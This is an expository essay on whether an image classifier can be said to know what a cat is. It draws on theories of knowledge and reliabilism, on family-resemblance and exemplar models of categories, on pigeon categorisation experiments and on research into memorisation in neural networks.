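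Whether the classifier's answer in the sofa example is safe depends on the household. If a dog also uses the sofa, the classifier could easily have answered "cat" to a picture of the dog, so its answer is unsafe. In a home with three cats and no dog, whose owners photograph only their pets, the answer could hardly have been wrong, so it would be safe even though the classifier had detected nothing about the cat. The answer of a program that always prints "cat" would also be safe in that home.

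Pritchard later added an ability condition, partly because of a similar case in which a man named Temp reads the temperature from a broken thermometer. The thermometer fluctuates at random, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room's temperature to match the reading. Temp's beliefs are true and could not easily be false, but no ability of his explains why he is right.

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Sosa compared a belief to an archer's shot. If one gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back, the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Sosa called a belief "apt" if it is true because of the believer's competence. He called apt belief "animal knowledge" and held that "reflective knowledge" also requires a well-founded view of one's own competence.

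In the pupil case, the answer is right because the network can detect a trait that separates cats from dogs. In the sofa case, the network is good at detecting sofas, which gives the right answer about the animal only because of the habits of cats and their photographers. That answer is therefore not apt, even in the home without a dog. Every competence needs suitable conditions, as eyesight needs light to respond to the animal. A defender of the sofa classifier could count a sofa used only by cats as such a condition, but that sofa lets the network answer correctly without responding to the animal at all.

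The table applies the four accounts to both cases, assuming that no foxes are about and that nobody submits pictures of empty sofas.

| Account | Pupils | Sofa, home with a cat and a dog | Sofa, home with only cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman's discrimination account | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Sensitivity | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Safety | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Apt belief | Passes | Fails | Fails |

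Only sensitivity and aptness rule out knowledge in the case of the sofa in every home. Sosa accepted that an apt belief can be unsafe, so he could count recognising a cat by its pupils as animal knowledge even where foxes are common, whereas Goldman's 1976 account would not count it as knowledge.

### Reliable over which pictures?

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Ordinary perception and memory are reliable in this sense, unlike wishful thinking and guesswork. The believer need not know that the process is reliable. Goldman held that someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence can still be justified in believing it after forgetting the evidence, even if they can no longer defend the belief. A justified belief can also be false, because a reliable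 process sometimes makes mistakes. Knowledge requires that the belief be true, and usually that it meet some further condition to exclude luck.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, a process's record across all or many of its uses, from local reliability, which concerns situations linked to the one at hand. The case of Henry's barn tests local reliability. Accuracy on a large set of test pictures is closer to global reliability, and it depends heavily on which pictures are in the set.

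Suppose a classifier labels 95 percent of cats and 95 percent of dogs correctly. Given 500 of each, it labels 475 cats and 25 dogs "cat", so 95 percent of its "cat" labels are right. Suppose the next set has 400 cats, 400 dogs and 200 foxes. The classifier has no label for foxes, and we can suppose it labels 150 of them "cat". It then gives that label to 380 cats, 20 dogs and 150 foxes, and only 69 percent of those labels are right.

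| Pictures | "Cat" answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 cats, 500 dogs | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| 900 cats, 100 dogs | 860 | 855 | 99% |
| 100 cats, 900 dogs | 140 | 95 | 68% |
| 400 cats, 400 dogs, 200 foxes | 550 | 380 | 69% |

The same network produced every row. Having nine dogs for every cat lowers its reliability as much as the foxes do, although it is no worse at telling cats from dogs. A reliabilist therefore has to say which pictures count when measuring reliability. Goldman deliberately left it vague whether a "tendency" to produce true beliefs means the actual long-run frequency or what would happen in realistic circumstances, because he thought our ordinary idea of justification is vague on this point. He also did not say exactly how reliable a process must be.

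Even after we choose the pictures, we have to say which process's success rate we are measuring. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine that Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes it is one. The events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so they have no success rate of their own. Only a type of process has one, and these events belong to countless types. Smith formed her belief by sight, from the shape of a leaf, and by looking through a solid obstruction, the window pane. Sight is fairly reliable and leaf shape may be more so, but people who try to identify trees behind solid obstructions usually fail.

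The same happens with the fox collection. Suppose 50 of the 550 "cat" answers depended on a flat face, and all 50 were correct. The other 500 depended on pointed ears, and 330 of those were correct. The classifier now correctly labels a Persian by its flat face. The process is 69 percent reliable if it is "answering 'cat'", 100 percent reliable if it is "answering 'cat' because of a flat face", and 76 percent reliable if it is "running the classifier", since 380 of the 400 dogs were also labeled correctly.

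Image-specificity can make reliability a poor test of knowledge. If we describe a process so narrowly that it covers only one photograph, its success rate is either 0 or 100 percent. Every correct answer, even a lucky guess, would then come from a perfectly reliable process. Goldman saw this problem in 1979. He thought people ordinarily describe processes broadly, but he could not give a precise rule.

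William Alston proposed that, for people, the relevant process is the function actually at work in forming the belief. Conee and Feldman reply that many functions are at work at once. One leads from a particular leaf shape to the belief that there is a maple, and a broader one leads from many leaf shapes to beliefs about many species. The same problem arises for computer programs, even though engineers can write down the exact function that a network computes. A network that assigns labels to all photographs also assigns "cat" to photographs with slit pupils, and both descriptions are correct.

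Describing the process by the features that caused the belief does not solve the problem either. In another of Conee and Feldman's examples, two people notice the tiny notches on the edge of a leaf and conclude that it is from an elm. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones counts the notches, divides by six and gets nine, which he has arbitrarily decided is the magic number for elms. Only elms have leaves like this, so a process defined by these features is perfectly reliable for both people, but only Smith's belief is justified. A classifier might resemble Jones. Its response to slit pupils could be a response to any thin, dark, vertical line, such as a zip on a cushion. StylEx can show that the pupils affected the output, but this would not rule out that possibility.

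Conee and Feldman consider the prospects for a solution to the generality problem "worse than bleak". Michael Bishop has argued that every theory of justification needs to solve it, which would make it a poor reason for rejecting reliabilism in particular. Conee (2013) disagrees in *The specificity of the generality problem* and describes a version specific to process reliabilism. Whether Bishop or Conee is right, a claim that the cat classifier is 95 percent reliable is incomplete unless it specifies both the pictures and the process.

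### What can the user learn?

A person who reads a classifier's answer forms a belief of her own. She might gain knowledge from a device that has none, just as people learn the temperature from a thermometer.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed this idea for computer simulations and called it computational reliabilism. The researcher is the believer, and the simulation is the reliable process. No one can check every step of a large computation, a limitation that Paul Humphreys had called epistemic opacity. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation usually produces trustworthy ones. They give four sources of evidence for this:

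- Verification and validation compare the program with the mathematics behind it and its results with the world.
- Robustness analysis checks whether different models give the same result.
- A history of successes and failures shows how well earlier simulations worked.
- Expert knowledge also counts, though Durán and Formanek consider it a rather weak source by itself.

They require more of the believer than Goldman did, because a researcher who relies on one of these checks must have reasons to think it is reliable.

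Suppose a worker at an animal shelter uses the sofa classifier on photographs from homes like those in the training pictures, and it has done well in tests on such photographs. By this standard, she is justified in believing its answers. Whether she also knows that a picture shows a cat depends on the account of knowledge. Her belief is no more sensitive than the classifier's answer, since the classifier would also answer "cat" for an empty sofa and she would believe it. But she may have the ability to choose a well-tested instrument for the kind of pictures she has, which the classifier lacks. On Sosa's account, her belief could therefore be apt even though the classifier's answer is not.

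Conversely, a worker who has never seen a test result and trusts the classifier because she likes its logo is not justified under Durán and Formanek's standard, however good the classifier is. If foxes enter the collection in the proportions above, only 69 percent of the "cat" answers will be true, even though the test report still gives 95 percent.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends computational reliabilism to algorithms more generally and argues against treating transparency as the source of justification. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, criticizes this use of the theory. He describes its supporters as wanting to get around opacity, justify beliefs about a system's reliability and reassure people that they can trust the technology. Achieving one of these aims may not achieve the others. For example, a good test report might justify the shelter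 worker's belief that the classifier is reliable for pets without giving her any reason to trust it with foxes.

Other critics think that computational reliabilism leaves out responsibility. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, objects that existing accounts of scientists' dependence on machines address either opacity or agency, but never both. According to *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, people must assess whether a system is trustworthy, rather than assume its results are correct, when errors could have serious moral or legal consequences. This seems right for users, even if Goldman was right that a belief can be justified without such an assessment. For example, if a shelter rehomes a fox because a program classified it as a cat, the program's usual reliability does not excuse the shelter.

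*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) applies a still broader standard to AI agents that people use as sources of knowledge, which includes virtues such as honesty and conscientiousness as well as competence. An image classifier can be competent, but it can't be honest or dishonest, because it has no way of saying something it takes to be false.

### Can a system without beliefs know anything?

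The discussion so far has treated the answer "cat" as if it were a belief. A critic can object that a classifier has no beliefs and so knows nothing, however reliable it is. Goldman, Nozick and Sosa all treated knowledge as a kind of belief, so their accounts do not by themselves answer the objection. A person who believes there is a cat in the room may act on that belief, for example by looking for the cat or moving a pet bird out of its reach. A classifier that only outputs labels does not act on the answer "cat" in this way. Wilfrid Sellars also required a knower to be able to give reasons.

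One reply is that telling things apart is more basic to knowledge than belief is. Goldman observed that people are tempted to say an automatic door "knows" someone is coming, because it reliably distinguishes something in front of it from nothing. He called such uses metaphorical or analogical, but held that the concept of knowledge has its roots in discrimination, such as an animal's ability to tell predators from prey. This supports the limited claim that the classifier may know cats from dogs, in the sense that Hamlet knows a hawk from a handsaw, without knowing that a particular picture shows a cat.

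Another reply is to lower the requirements for belief. Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This approach is useful for a chess program, whose moves are hard to predict otherwise. It is much less useful for a cat classifier, because saying that the classifier believes the picture shows a cat lets us predict only its label.

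A bolder reply is that knowledge doesn't require belief. Colin Radford described a man who insists he knows no English history but correctly gives the date of Elizabeth I's death, which he once learned and has forgotten learning. Radford thought the man knew the date without believing it. But the man has many other beliefs and lacks only confidence in this one, so the example is weak support for attributing knowledge to something that has no beliefs.

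Recent work on AI often credits machines with a lower grade of knowledge but not a higher one. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge. It accepts that knowledge requires reliability but holds that reflective knowledge also requires explicit arguments for one's methods of reasoning. Human groups improve their knowledge by examining its grounds, which the paper says current AI does not do. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) similarly holds that results machines pass only to one another are animal knowledge at most. On its account, nobody knows these results in the fuller sense until someone has a perspective on how the machines selected them.

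It is debatable whether a cat classifier has even animal knowledge, the lower grade. Sosa extended it to non-human animals, but they plausibly have beliefs that guide what they do, which a classifier may lack. Linda Zagzebski's account, which *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* contrasts with Sosa's, is stricter and holds that knowledge arises from acts of intellectual virtue, which include a desire for cognitive contact with reality. A classifier has no such desire, so on her account it would know nothing, even if it never made a mistake. But her condition may be too strong for people as well, because someone who notices a cat while thinking about dinner seems to know it is there without any particular desire for the truth.

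*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) compared how language models' confidence changes in response to evidence with the norms of Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as degrees of confidence that obey the rules of probability. The models followed the Bayesian assumptions about confirming evidence but not those about disconfirming or irrelevant evidence. The paper suggests that the models therefore lack justified belief in the Bayesian sense, but adds that this does not settle whether they have beliefs or knowledge.

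A language model can at least receive new evidence about a question it has already answered, but an ordinary image classifier with fixed parameters cannot. If it labels a fox as a cat, it cannot take the correction as input, and it will give the same answer the next time it receives that picture. This is a better reason to deny that it has beliefs than its inability to state reasons, since a dog cannot state reasons either but may stop barking at a stone cat after sniffing it.

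## Must all cats share a feature for anyone to know the category?

None of the accounts of knowledge considered so far depends on how many pictures share the feature that led to a correct answer. But ZDNet's writer expected a program that really knew cats to respond to features common to many pictures of them. We can test this expectation by asking whether people and animals know categories whose members have no feature in common.

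All cats share ancestry and much of their DNA. But nobody can see DNA in a photograph, and people recognised cats long before they knew about DNA. ZDNet's criterion is about visible likeness, and pictures often leave out even traits that nearly all cats have. A close-up of a cat's face, for example, doesn't show its tail.

### Family resemblance

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Chess has a winner, but a child's game of throwing a ball against a wall does not. He found overlapping similarities, like those of build, eye colour and gait among relatives, but no feature that every game shares. Rosch and Mervis illustrate this pattern in *Family Resemblances* (1975) with four items, AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares a letter with at least one other, but no letter appears in all four.

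Rosch and Mervis tested whether everyday categories have this structure. They asked 400 students to list attributes of 20 items from each of six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles. In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Some of these shared attributes also applied to many things outside the category, such as being something you eat, which is true of bread as well as fruit.

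Each attribute's score was the number of items in the category that had it, and each item's family resemblance was the sum of its attributes' scores. Items with higher sums tended to be those that other people had rated as more typical, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two.

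Rosch and Mervis used this last result to explain why their students kept insisting that all members of a category have a lot in common, even when they couldn't name a shared feature. People who hear "vehicle" think of cars and trucks, which have a lot in common, and forget sleds and elevators. The expectation about cats in the ZDNet article may have a similar origin.

However, "cat" is probably not a category like "furniture". Rosch and Mervis distinguished such broad categories from basic-level ones, such as "chair" and "car", the level at which people usually name objects. When students listed attributes for 15 pictures from each of six basic-level categories, many more attributes applied to every member than in the broad categories. So the findings about furniture don't show that cats lack common features. Even at the basic level, many attributes belonged to only some members, and these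 predicted which cars or lamps people found typical.

A common feature can also be useless for sorting. Rosch and Mervis relate family resemblance to cue validity, which is how often a cue occurs in one category divided by how often it occurs in all the categories being compared. Suppose we have 100 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs. Fur is visible in 98 of the cat photographs and all of the dog photographs, while slit pupils are visible in 30 of the cat photographs and none of the dog photographs. The cue validity of fur for cats is 98/198, or 0.49, and that of slit pupils is 1. It would therefore make sense for a classifier to ignore fur, even though it is more common, and use slit pupils wherever they are visible.

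People also use categories without agreeing on where they end. In *Natural categories*, a 1978 study, thirty students went through 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" in two sessions, judging whether the first belonged to the second. They agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but disagreed about bookends, and they often changed their answers about such borderline cases between sessions. We would not conclude that these students don't know what furniture is.

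### A rule with no common feature

Suppose a program labels a photograph "cat" whenever it shows at least two of three features: pointed ears, slit pupils and a short muzzle. A photograph that shows slit pupils and a short muzzle gets the label even without pointed ears. Either of the other two features can also be missing if the remaining two are present, so no single feature is common to every combination the program accepts.

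| Photograph | Features whose removal changes the answer |
|---|---|
| 110 | Ears, pupils |
| 101 | Ears, muzzle |
| 011 | Pupils, muzzle |
| 111 | None |

The rule stays the same, but different features matter in different photographs, as with the weighted dog score in the discussion of StylEx. For the cat with all three features, removing any one of them doesn't change the result.

The example proves that a general rule can cover cases with no feature in common, so step 3 of ZDNet's argument is false if it means that every cat picture must share one. It doesn't prove that any actual network follows such a rule. A program that had stored the four accepted combinations would give the same answers as one that applied the rule, and with only eight possible inputs, we could not tell the two apart by their answers. The cat and dog classifier in the StylEx experiment doesn't need this defence,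 because it responded to ears, eyes and mouths across many pictures.

A critic could object that the four combinations do have something in common, since each includes at least two of the three features. Wittgenstein considered a similar reply, that all games share the property of having one or another of the overlapping likenesses, and dismissed it as playing with words. The reply is better for a counting rule, which is more than a list of alternatives. But it changes ZDNet's criterion, because the shared feature is now that the pictures satisfy the rule. StylEx would never list this as an attribute, because it is not a visible part of any picture.

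### Typical cats and remembered cats

Psychologists have two main theories of how people sort things without a fixed list of required features. According to prototype theory, people compare new things with a summary they have formed of the category, roughly its average or most typical member. According to exemplar theory, they compare new things with individual members they remember. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed an exemplar model in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky generalised it in 1986.

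In a common form of Nosofsky's model, the similarity between a new item i and a remembered item j is

similarity(i, j) = exp(−c × Σ wₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|)

Here xᵢₖ is the value of item i on feature k, and wₖ is the attention given to feature k. The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls as items become more different. The probability of answering "cat" is the new item's total similarity to all remembered cats, divided by its total similarity to all remembered cats and dogs.

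To apply this to the two-of-three rule, suppose someone has seen 110, 101 and 011 labeled "cat", and 100, 010 and 001 labeled "dog". All three features get equal attention, and c is set so that each mismatch multiplies the similarity by 0.2. Two mismatches therefore give a similarity of 0.04, and three give 0.008.

| Photograph | Similarity to remembered cats | Similarity to remembered dogs | Probability of "cat" |
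|---|---|---|---|
| 111 (new) | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 110 (seen before) | 1.08 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 100 (seen before) | 0.41 | 1.08 | 0.27 |
| 000 (new) | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The model predicts that the person will answer "cat" more often for 111, a photograph they have never seen, than for 110, which they have seen. This is because 111 is one feature away from every remembered cat and two away from every remembered dog, whereas 110 is one feature away from two of the dogs. The model makes this prediction for any mismatch factor between 0 and 1. Memory for individual cases can therefore make the most typical member the easiest to classify, even though the person has stored no summary of the category.

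Prototype and exemplar theories differ more about unusual members. A Sphynx is far from the average cat, so a prototype model may misclassify it, but an exemplar model can recognise a Sphynx after storing just one other. If people rely even partly on exemplars, their knowledge of cats includes details of particular cats, so a classifier's use of such details can't by itself show that it doesn't know what a cat is.

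Psychologists have tested the two-of-three rule on pigeons. Huber (2001), in *Feature Learning*, reports that Lea and Harrison (1978) trained birds on the six combinations used above, and that the birds then sorted the remaining two correctly. This result is ambiguous because, as the exemplar calculation shows, the birds could have learned how much each feature counts or remembered six whole patterns.

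Huber therefore used many more pictures. He drew schematic faces with four features: the distance between the eyes, the height of the forehead, the length of the nose and the position of the mouth. Each feature could have the value −1, 0 or +1, giving 81 possible faces. The 31 faces with a positive sum formed one category and the 31 with a negative sum formed the other. No single feature reliably indicated the category, since only 55 percent of the positive faces had the value +1 on any given feature.

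After three weeks, the birds sorted the faces almost perfectly. Two birds completed the experiment, and when Huber raised the number of faces from 20 to 60, they responded very accurately to the new ones from the start. They pecked faster as the sum of the features rose, and all four features had an effect. For one bird, the sum did not fully explain the pecking rate. Huber thinks memory of particular faces may have contributed, since some had appeared up to 53 times. This is good evidence that an animal can learn a category without a common feature, though it comes from very few animals and very simple drawings.

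### What did pigeons learn from photographs?

The best-known pigeon experiment used photographs much like those in an image classifier's training set. In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed five pigeons more than 1,200 colour slides of varied scenes, about 80 in each session. Roughly half contained at least one person, who might be near or far, partly hidden, and of any age. Pecking earned food only when a person was in the picture. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) report that the birds learned quickly and also distinguished new pictures with people from new pictures without them.

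When an animal succeeds with realistic photographs, it isn't always clear what it has learned (Herbranson, 2017), so the pigeons may not have learned what a person looks like. Huber mentions monkeys that had learned a similar task but kept making mistakes on pictures with patches of red, such as a piece of watermelon on a table.

Sharon Greene investigated this problem in 1983 by training pigeons on pictures with and without a particular person. When she added the person to scenes that had earned no food, the birds mostly responded as if the person were not there. They also kept pecking at scenes from which she had removed the person. Their responses depended much more on the background than on the person.

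*Exemplar Memory and Discrimination*, by Chase and Heinemann, describes another of Greene's experiments, in which pigeons had to peck at the first presentation of a scene and ignore its repetition. Greene had photographed each scene twice in quick succession, and always showed the same photograph first. When she reversed the order, the birds did worse. They had relied largely on tiny differences between the two photographs, and had not learned to recognise repetition.

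Pigeons can also sort pictures when there is no category to learn. In 1984, Vaughan and Greene randomly divided 320 pictures into two sets of 160 and rewarded the birds with food for only one set. The pigeons learned to tell the sets apart, and Chase and Heinemann report that they could still do so two years later. In an unpublished follow-up by Heinemann and others, pigeons learned to peck one key for 320 arbitrary slides and another key for 320 more, and their errors fell to about 20 percent.

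ZDNet's doubt is justified here. The pictures in each set had no resemblance that distinguished them from the other pictures, so the birds could not use what they had learned to sort a new one. Correct answers on familiar pictures are therefore weak evidence that an animal or a program has learned a category.

But relying on particular pictures doesn't rule out knowing something general. In a later version of the people experiment, four pigeons learned to sort 80 photographs, which the experimenters then cut into small squares and shuffled. Even with 256 shuffled squares, the birds could generally still sort familiar photographs, presumably by small patches of colour, but they did much worse on new photographs shuffled the same way.

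The experimenters also pasted people onto backgrounds from the pictures without people. The two birds that had earned food for pictures with people responded to these composites as they did to other pictures of people, even when the person was new and the background familiar. The two birds with the opposite training gave intermediate responses. Four birds are too few to explain this difference, but the results suggest that the same animal can use image-specific details for familiar pictures and features of people for new ones.

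All of these tests used pictures. *Picture perception in birds* examines whether birds see objects in pictures as people do. A pigeon that pecks at photographs of people might not connect them with the person who feeds it. This possibility limits what we can conclude about the pigeon's knowledge of people, but not about its ability to sort the photographs.

### From rote learning to concepts

Herrnstein distinguished five levels of categorisation in 1990, which help to separate these abilities:

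1. In discrimination, an animal tells one stimulus from another.
2. In categorisation by rote, it learns a list of items that call for the same response, as Vaughan and Greene's pigeons did.
3. In open-ended categorisation, it extends the response to new items that resemble the old ones.
4. With a concept, what it learns about some members carries over to others to a greater degree than their resemblance would explain.
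5. With abstract relations, it responds to how things are related, for example whether two pictures are the same.

The pigeons in Herrnstein and Loveland's experiment reached at least the third level, open-ended categorisation. *Digital embryos*, a study of pigeons and computer-generated shapes, also treats success with new members of a category as proof of this ability. An image classifier passes the same test if it does well on new photographs from the same source as its training photographs.

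Evidence for the fourth level comes from animals that learn something new about part of a category. *Mechanisms of object recognition*, a review of pigeon research, describes experiments in which birds gave the same response to two kinds of object that did not look alike. When the birds later learned a new response to one kind, they began to give it to the other kind too.

Vaughan found such an effect even with arbitrary sets of pictures. He repeatedly reversed which set earned food, and eventually the pigeons needed to see only a few pictures after each reversal to change their responses to the rest. By Herrnstein's definition, they had something like a concept, even though its members shared only a history of being rewarded together, with no common visible feature or special resemblance.

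Meeting the test for a higher level therefore doesn't guarantee passing the test for a lower one. Vaughan's birds met the test for a concept, but they could not have passed the test for an open-ended category, which sounds easier, because they had no way to tell which set a new picture belonged to. The birds could transfer what they learned within a set without a shared feature, but recognising new members does require some resemblance.

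### Can association alone produce a category?

Simple models of associative learning put ZDNet's contrast between association and knowledge to the test. Huber discusses a model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, in which each feature has an associative strength and an animal's expectation of food is the sum of the strengths of the features present. After each trial, the strength V of every feature present changes by

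ΔV = a × (outcome − sum of strengths)

The outcome is 1 if food arrives and 0 if it does not, and a is a small learning rate. If a learner sees all eight combinations of the two-of-three rule equally often, and food follows the four that count as cats, then after long training each of the three features has a strength near 0.5. The setting, which is present on every trial, has a strength near −0.25. The totals are 1.25 for three features, 0.75 for two, 0.25 for one and −0.25 for none. A cut-off at 0.5 reproduces the rule exactly, and the most typical cat, which has all three features, has the highest total.

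Real pigeons behave somewhat like this. In *Multiple Feature Use in Pigeons' Category Discrimination*, pigeons learned a category that depended on three visual dimensions. All three came to influence the pigeons' behaviour, and tended to do so more equally as training went on.

The same formula shows how common features can gain influence without anyone selecting them. Suppose ten rewarded pictures each have one shared element and one unique element. Every picture strengthens the shared element, but only one strengthens each unique element. If all strengths start at zero and learning continues until each picture's total is 1, the shared element ends at 10/11, or 0.91, and each unique element at 0.09. A new picture with the shared element immediately gets a total of 0.91. The calculation would be the same if the shared element were part of the background, such as a kitchen floor. Wasserman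 (2024), in *The pigeon as a model of complex visual processing and category learning*, describes a model of this kind, which combines category-specific and stimulus-specific elements with error-driven learning.

Adding up separate features is not enough to identify some categories. Turner and Wasserman (2023), in *The pigeon as a machine*, describe pigeons that sorted striped patches differing in the width and tilt of their bars. If we plot width against tilt, one category forms a ring inside the other's. Every width and every tilt in the inner ring also occurs in the outer one, so neither property alone shows that a patch belongs to the inner category. In a harder version, the experimenters cut each ring into four sections and divided the sections between the categories.

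Pigeons learned both tasks, and Turner and Wasserman's model reproduced their learning curves with two adjustable parameters. The model links each small region of the plot to a response, spreads what it learns to neighbouring regions and corrects the links after each mistake. It has no separate weights for width and tilt. In tests after the ring task, both the birds and the model did better on patches just beyond the trained rings than on the trained patches, but were right only about 60 percent of the time on patches in the gap between the rings.

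Turner and Wasserman conclude that associative learning may be enough to explain how pigeons categorise. They compared tasks that a one-property rule can solve, such as "wide bars go left", with tasks that require combining width and tilt. People learn the one-property tasks much faster, but pigeons learn both kinds equally fast. *Categorization*, a review of animal research, describes the same result in an earlier experiment with eight birds on each task. These results suggest that pigeons don't look for simple rules as people do.

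Turner and Wasserman tried only one kind of associative model and acknowledge that pigeons might use more sophisticated strategies under other conditions. The model's close fit shows that association could produce the behaviour, but another process might produce it too. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species* also argues that similar-looking graphs from different animals don't imply similar processes. It adds that there is virtually no evidence that pigeons solve complex tasks differently from monkeys, though the comparison of one-property and combined tasks seems to be a counterexample.

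The model also starts with the width and tilt of the bars, whereas an animal looking at a photograph must first find out which properties matter. Even when all members of a simple category share a feature, it does not help a learner that cannot detect it. In one experiment, pigeons failed in 49 sessions to learn to tell whether a dot was inside or outside a closed curve, although all the "inside" pictures had this relation in common. They succeeded only after the experimenters had coloured the inside red and gradually darkened it to black, and even then their success with new curves was limited.

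These objections concern whether association explains everything pigeons do. They don't show that association and knowledge are opposed, since associations can produce a general rule that extends to new cases. Associations can also produce a habit of responding to backgrounds, so knowing that a process is associative doesn't help much in deciding whether its result is knowledge.

### Which kind of commonality survives?

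ZDNet's criterion could be weakened to require that cat pictures overlap more with each other than with pictures of other animals, in the features that the classifier uses. Overlap alone would be too weak a requirement, because a series of shared features can connect cats to very different animals. A cat shares its slit pupils with a fox, the fox shares its long muzzle with a dog, and the dog shares its floppy ears with a rabbit. Rosch and Mervis avoided this problem by also considering contrasting categories, and found that typical members share many attributes with their own category and few with others.

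We could also require that each feature count in the same direction in every picture, as in the two-of-three rule and Huber's faces. Slit pupils would then always favour "cat", even in photographs where they didn't change the answer. This is a useful test for simple rules but too strict as a general requirement, because it would exclude the ring categories, where widening the bars can move a patch into or out of the inner ring, depending on the bars' initial width and tilt.

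Exemplar theory suggests a more flexible requirement, that the same measure of similarity apply to every picture. Each picture is compared with the same remembered cases, using a formula and attention weights that stay the same across pictures. The features that matter most can still differ from picture to picture, so a Sphynx can count as a cat because it resembles a few other Sphynxes. But this requirement is easy to meet, since a classifier with fixed parameters applies the same function to every photograph, and a pigeon could use one measure of similarity for 320 arbitrary slides.

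So the measure must also place new cats closer to known cats than to known dogs. This requirement excludes the arbitrary slides, where a new picture's resemblance to a rewarded one is no evidence that it belongs to the rewarded set. It keeps the reasonable part of ZDNet's criterion, that knowledge of a category must extend beyond single images, but drops the demand that the images share a feature.

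A classifier can meet even this requirement for the wrong reasons. As in the sofa case, a measure that depends mostly on backgrounds could place new cats from the same collection near the known ones. Greene found the same weakness in her pigeons when she moved a person from one background to another.

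## Does remembering single images rule out knowledge of the category?

Vaughan and Greene's pigeons learned 320 arbitrary pictures one by one. Neural networks can do the same with more than a million, so a cat classifier might get its training pictures right from memory alone. Memorisation is the sense of "image-specific" that would most support ZDNet's doubt. But classifiers that do well on new photographs also memorise, and some of what they memorise seems to help them.

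### Networks that fit random labels

The best-known demonstration is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). The researchers took CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, including cats and dogs, and replaced every training label with a random one, so one cat might be labeled "truck" and the next "frog". They then trained several kinds of network on these labels with the usual settings.

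| Network | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Simple network with three hidden layers | 52.39% | 10.48% |

In all six cases, the network gave at least 99.8 percent of the training pictures their assigned labels. On new pictures, the networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing, which is right 10 percent of the time. A network also learned 95.2 percent of random labels on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

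As with the pigeons, success on the training pictures is therefore very weak evidence that a network has learned a category.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that training accuracy is evidence of accuracy on new pictures from the same source when a learning method can choose only from a fairly inflexible set of classifiers. With enough data, the two accuracies are then probably close. Large networks are so flexible that this guarantee is uninformative. Many of them do well on new pictures anyway, and a popular explanation is that training favours simple solutions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects these kinds of simplicity to accuracy on new cases.

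The random-label experiment doesn't show that networks trained on true labels only memorise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The networks had evidently learned the pattern in the true labels and memorised the random ones. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) that networks tend to learn simple patterns first.

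The two kinds of learning also differ in whether separately trained networks classify new pictures the same way. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks from different random starting points on the same random labels, and the networks then classified test pictures differently from one another. Networks that have learned to generalise tend to give matching classifications.

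The cat and dog classifier in the StylEx experiment did far better than chance on its test pictures, so it can't have only memorised its training pictures, unless the test pictures were near copies of them.

### Why a learner might need to remember one cat

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that in many realistic cases a learner has to memorise single examples to be as accurate as possible. His argument goes as follows:

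1. A category contains many subtypes, for example cats of one breed seen from one angle. A few subtypes are common and very many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a sizeable share of all pictures. Statisticians call this a long tail.
2. A training set will therefore contain only one picture of many subtypes.
3. The other training pictures don't always reveal the right label for such a picture. A learner that has seen only furry cats may not recognise the first Sphynx, and then it can get that picture right only by memorising the label.
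4. When new pictures of the same subtype turn up, a learner that memorised the first one is more likely to label them correctly.
5. Some single pictures belong to freak subtypes that will almost never recur, so memorising them is useless. But a learner can't tell from one picture whether its subtype is rare or a freak.
6. A learner that refuses to memorise single pictures therefore loses accuracy on the rare subtypes. To avoid this loss, it has to memorise the freaks as well.

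Suppose we train a classifier on n = 10,000 photographs. If a subtype makes up a fraction p of all photographs, the probability that it appears exactly once in the training set is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The table applies this formula to an invented population.

| | Number of subtypes | Frequency of each | Expected number seen exactly once | Share of new photographs these make up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 368 | 3.7% |
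| Freak | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99 | 0.01% |

The classifier's training data includes 467 pictures that are each the only one of their subtype. It can't distinguish the 368 worth memorising from the other 99, which are outliers. If it would otherwise get all these subtypes wrong, ignoring the 467 pictures lowers its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. Memorising the 99 outliers gains almost nothing, but does no harm here.

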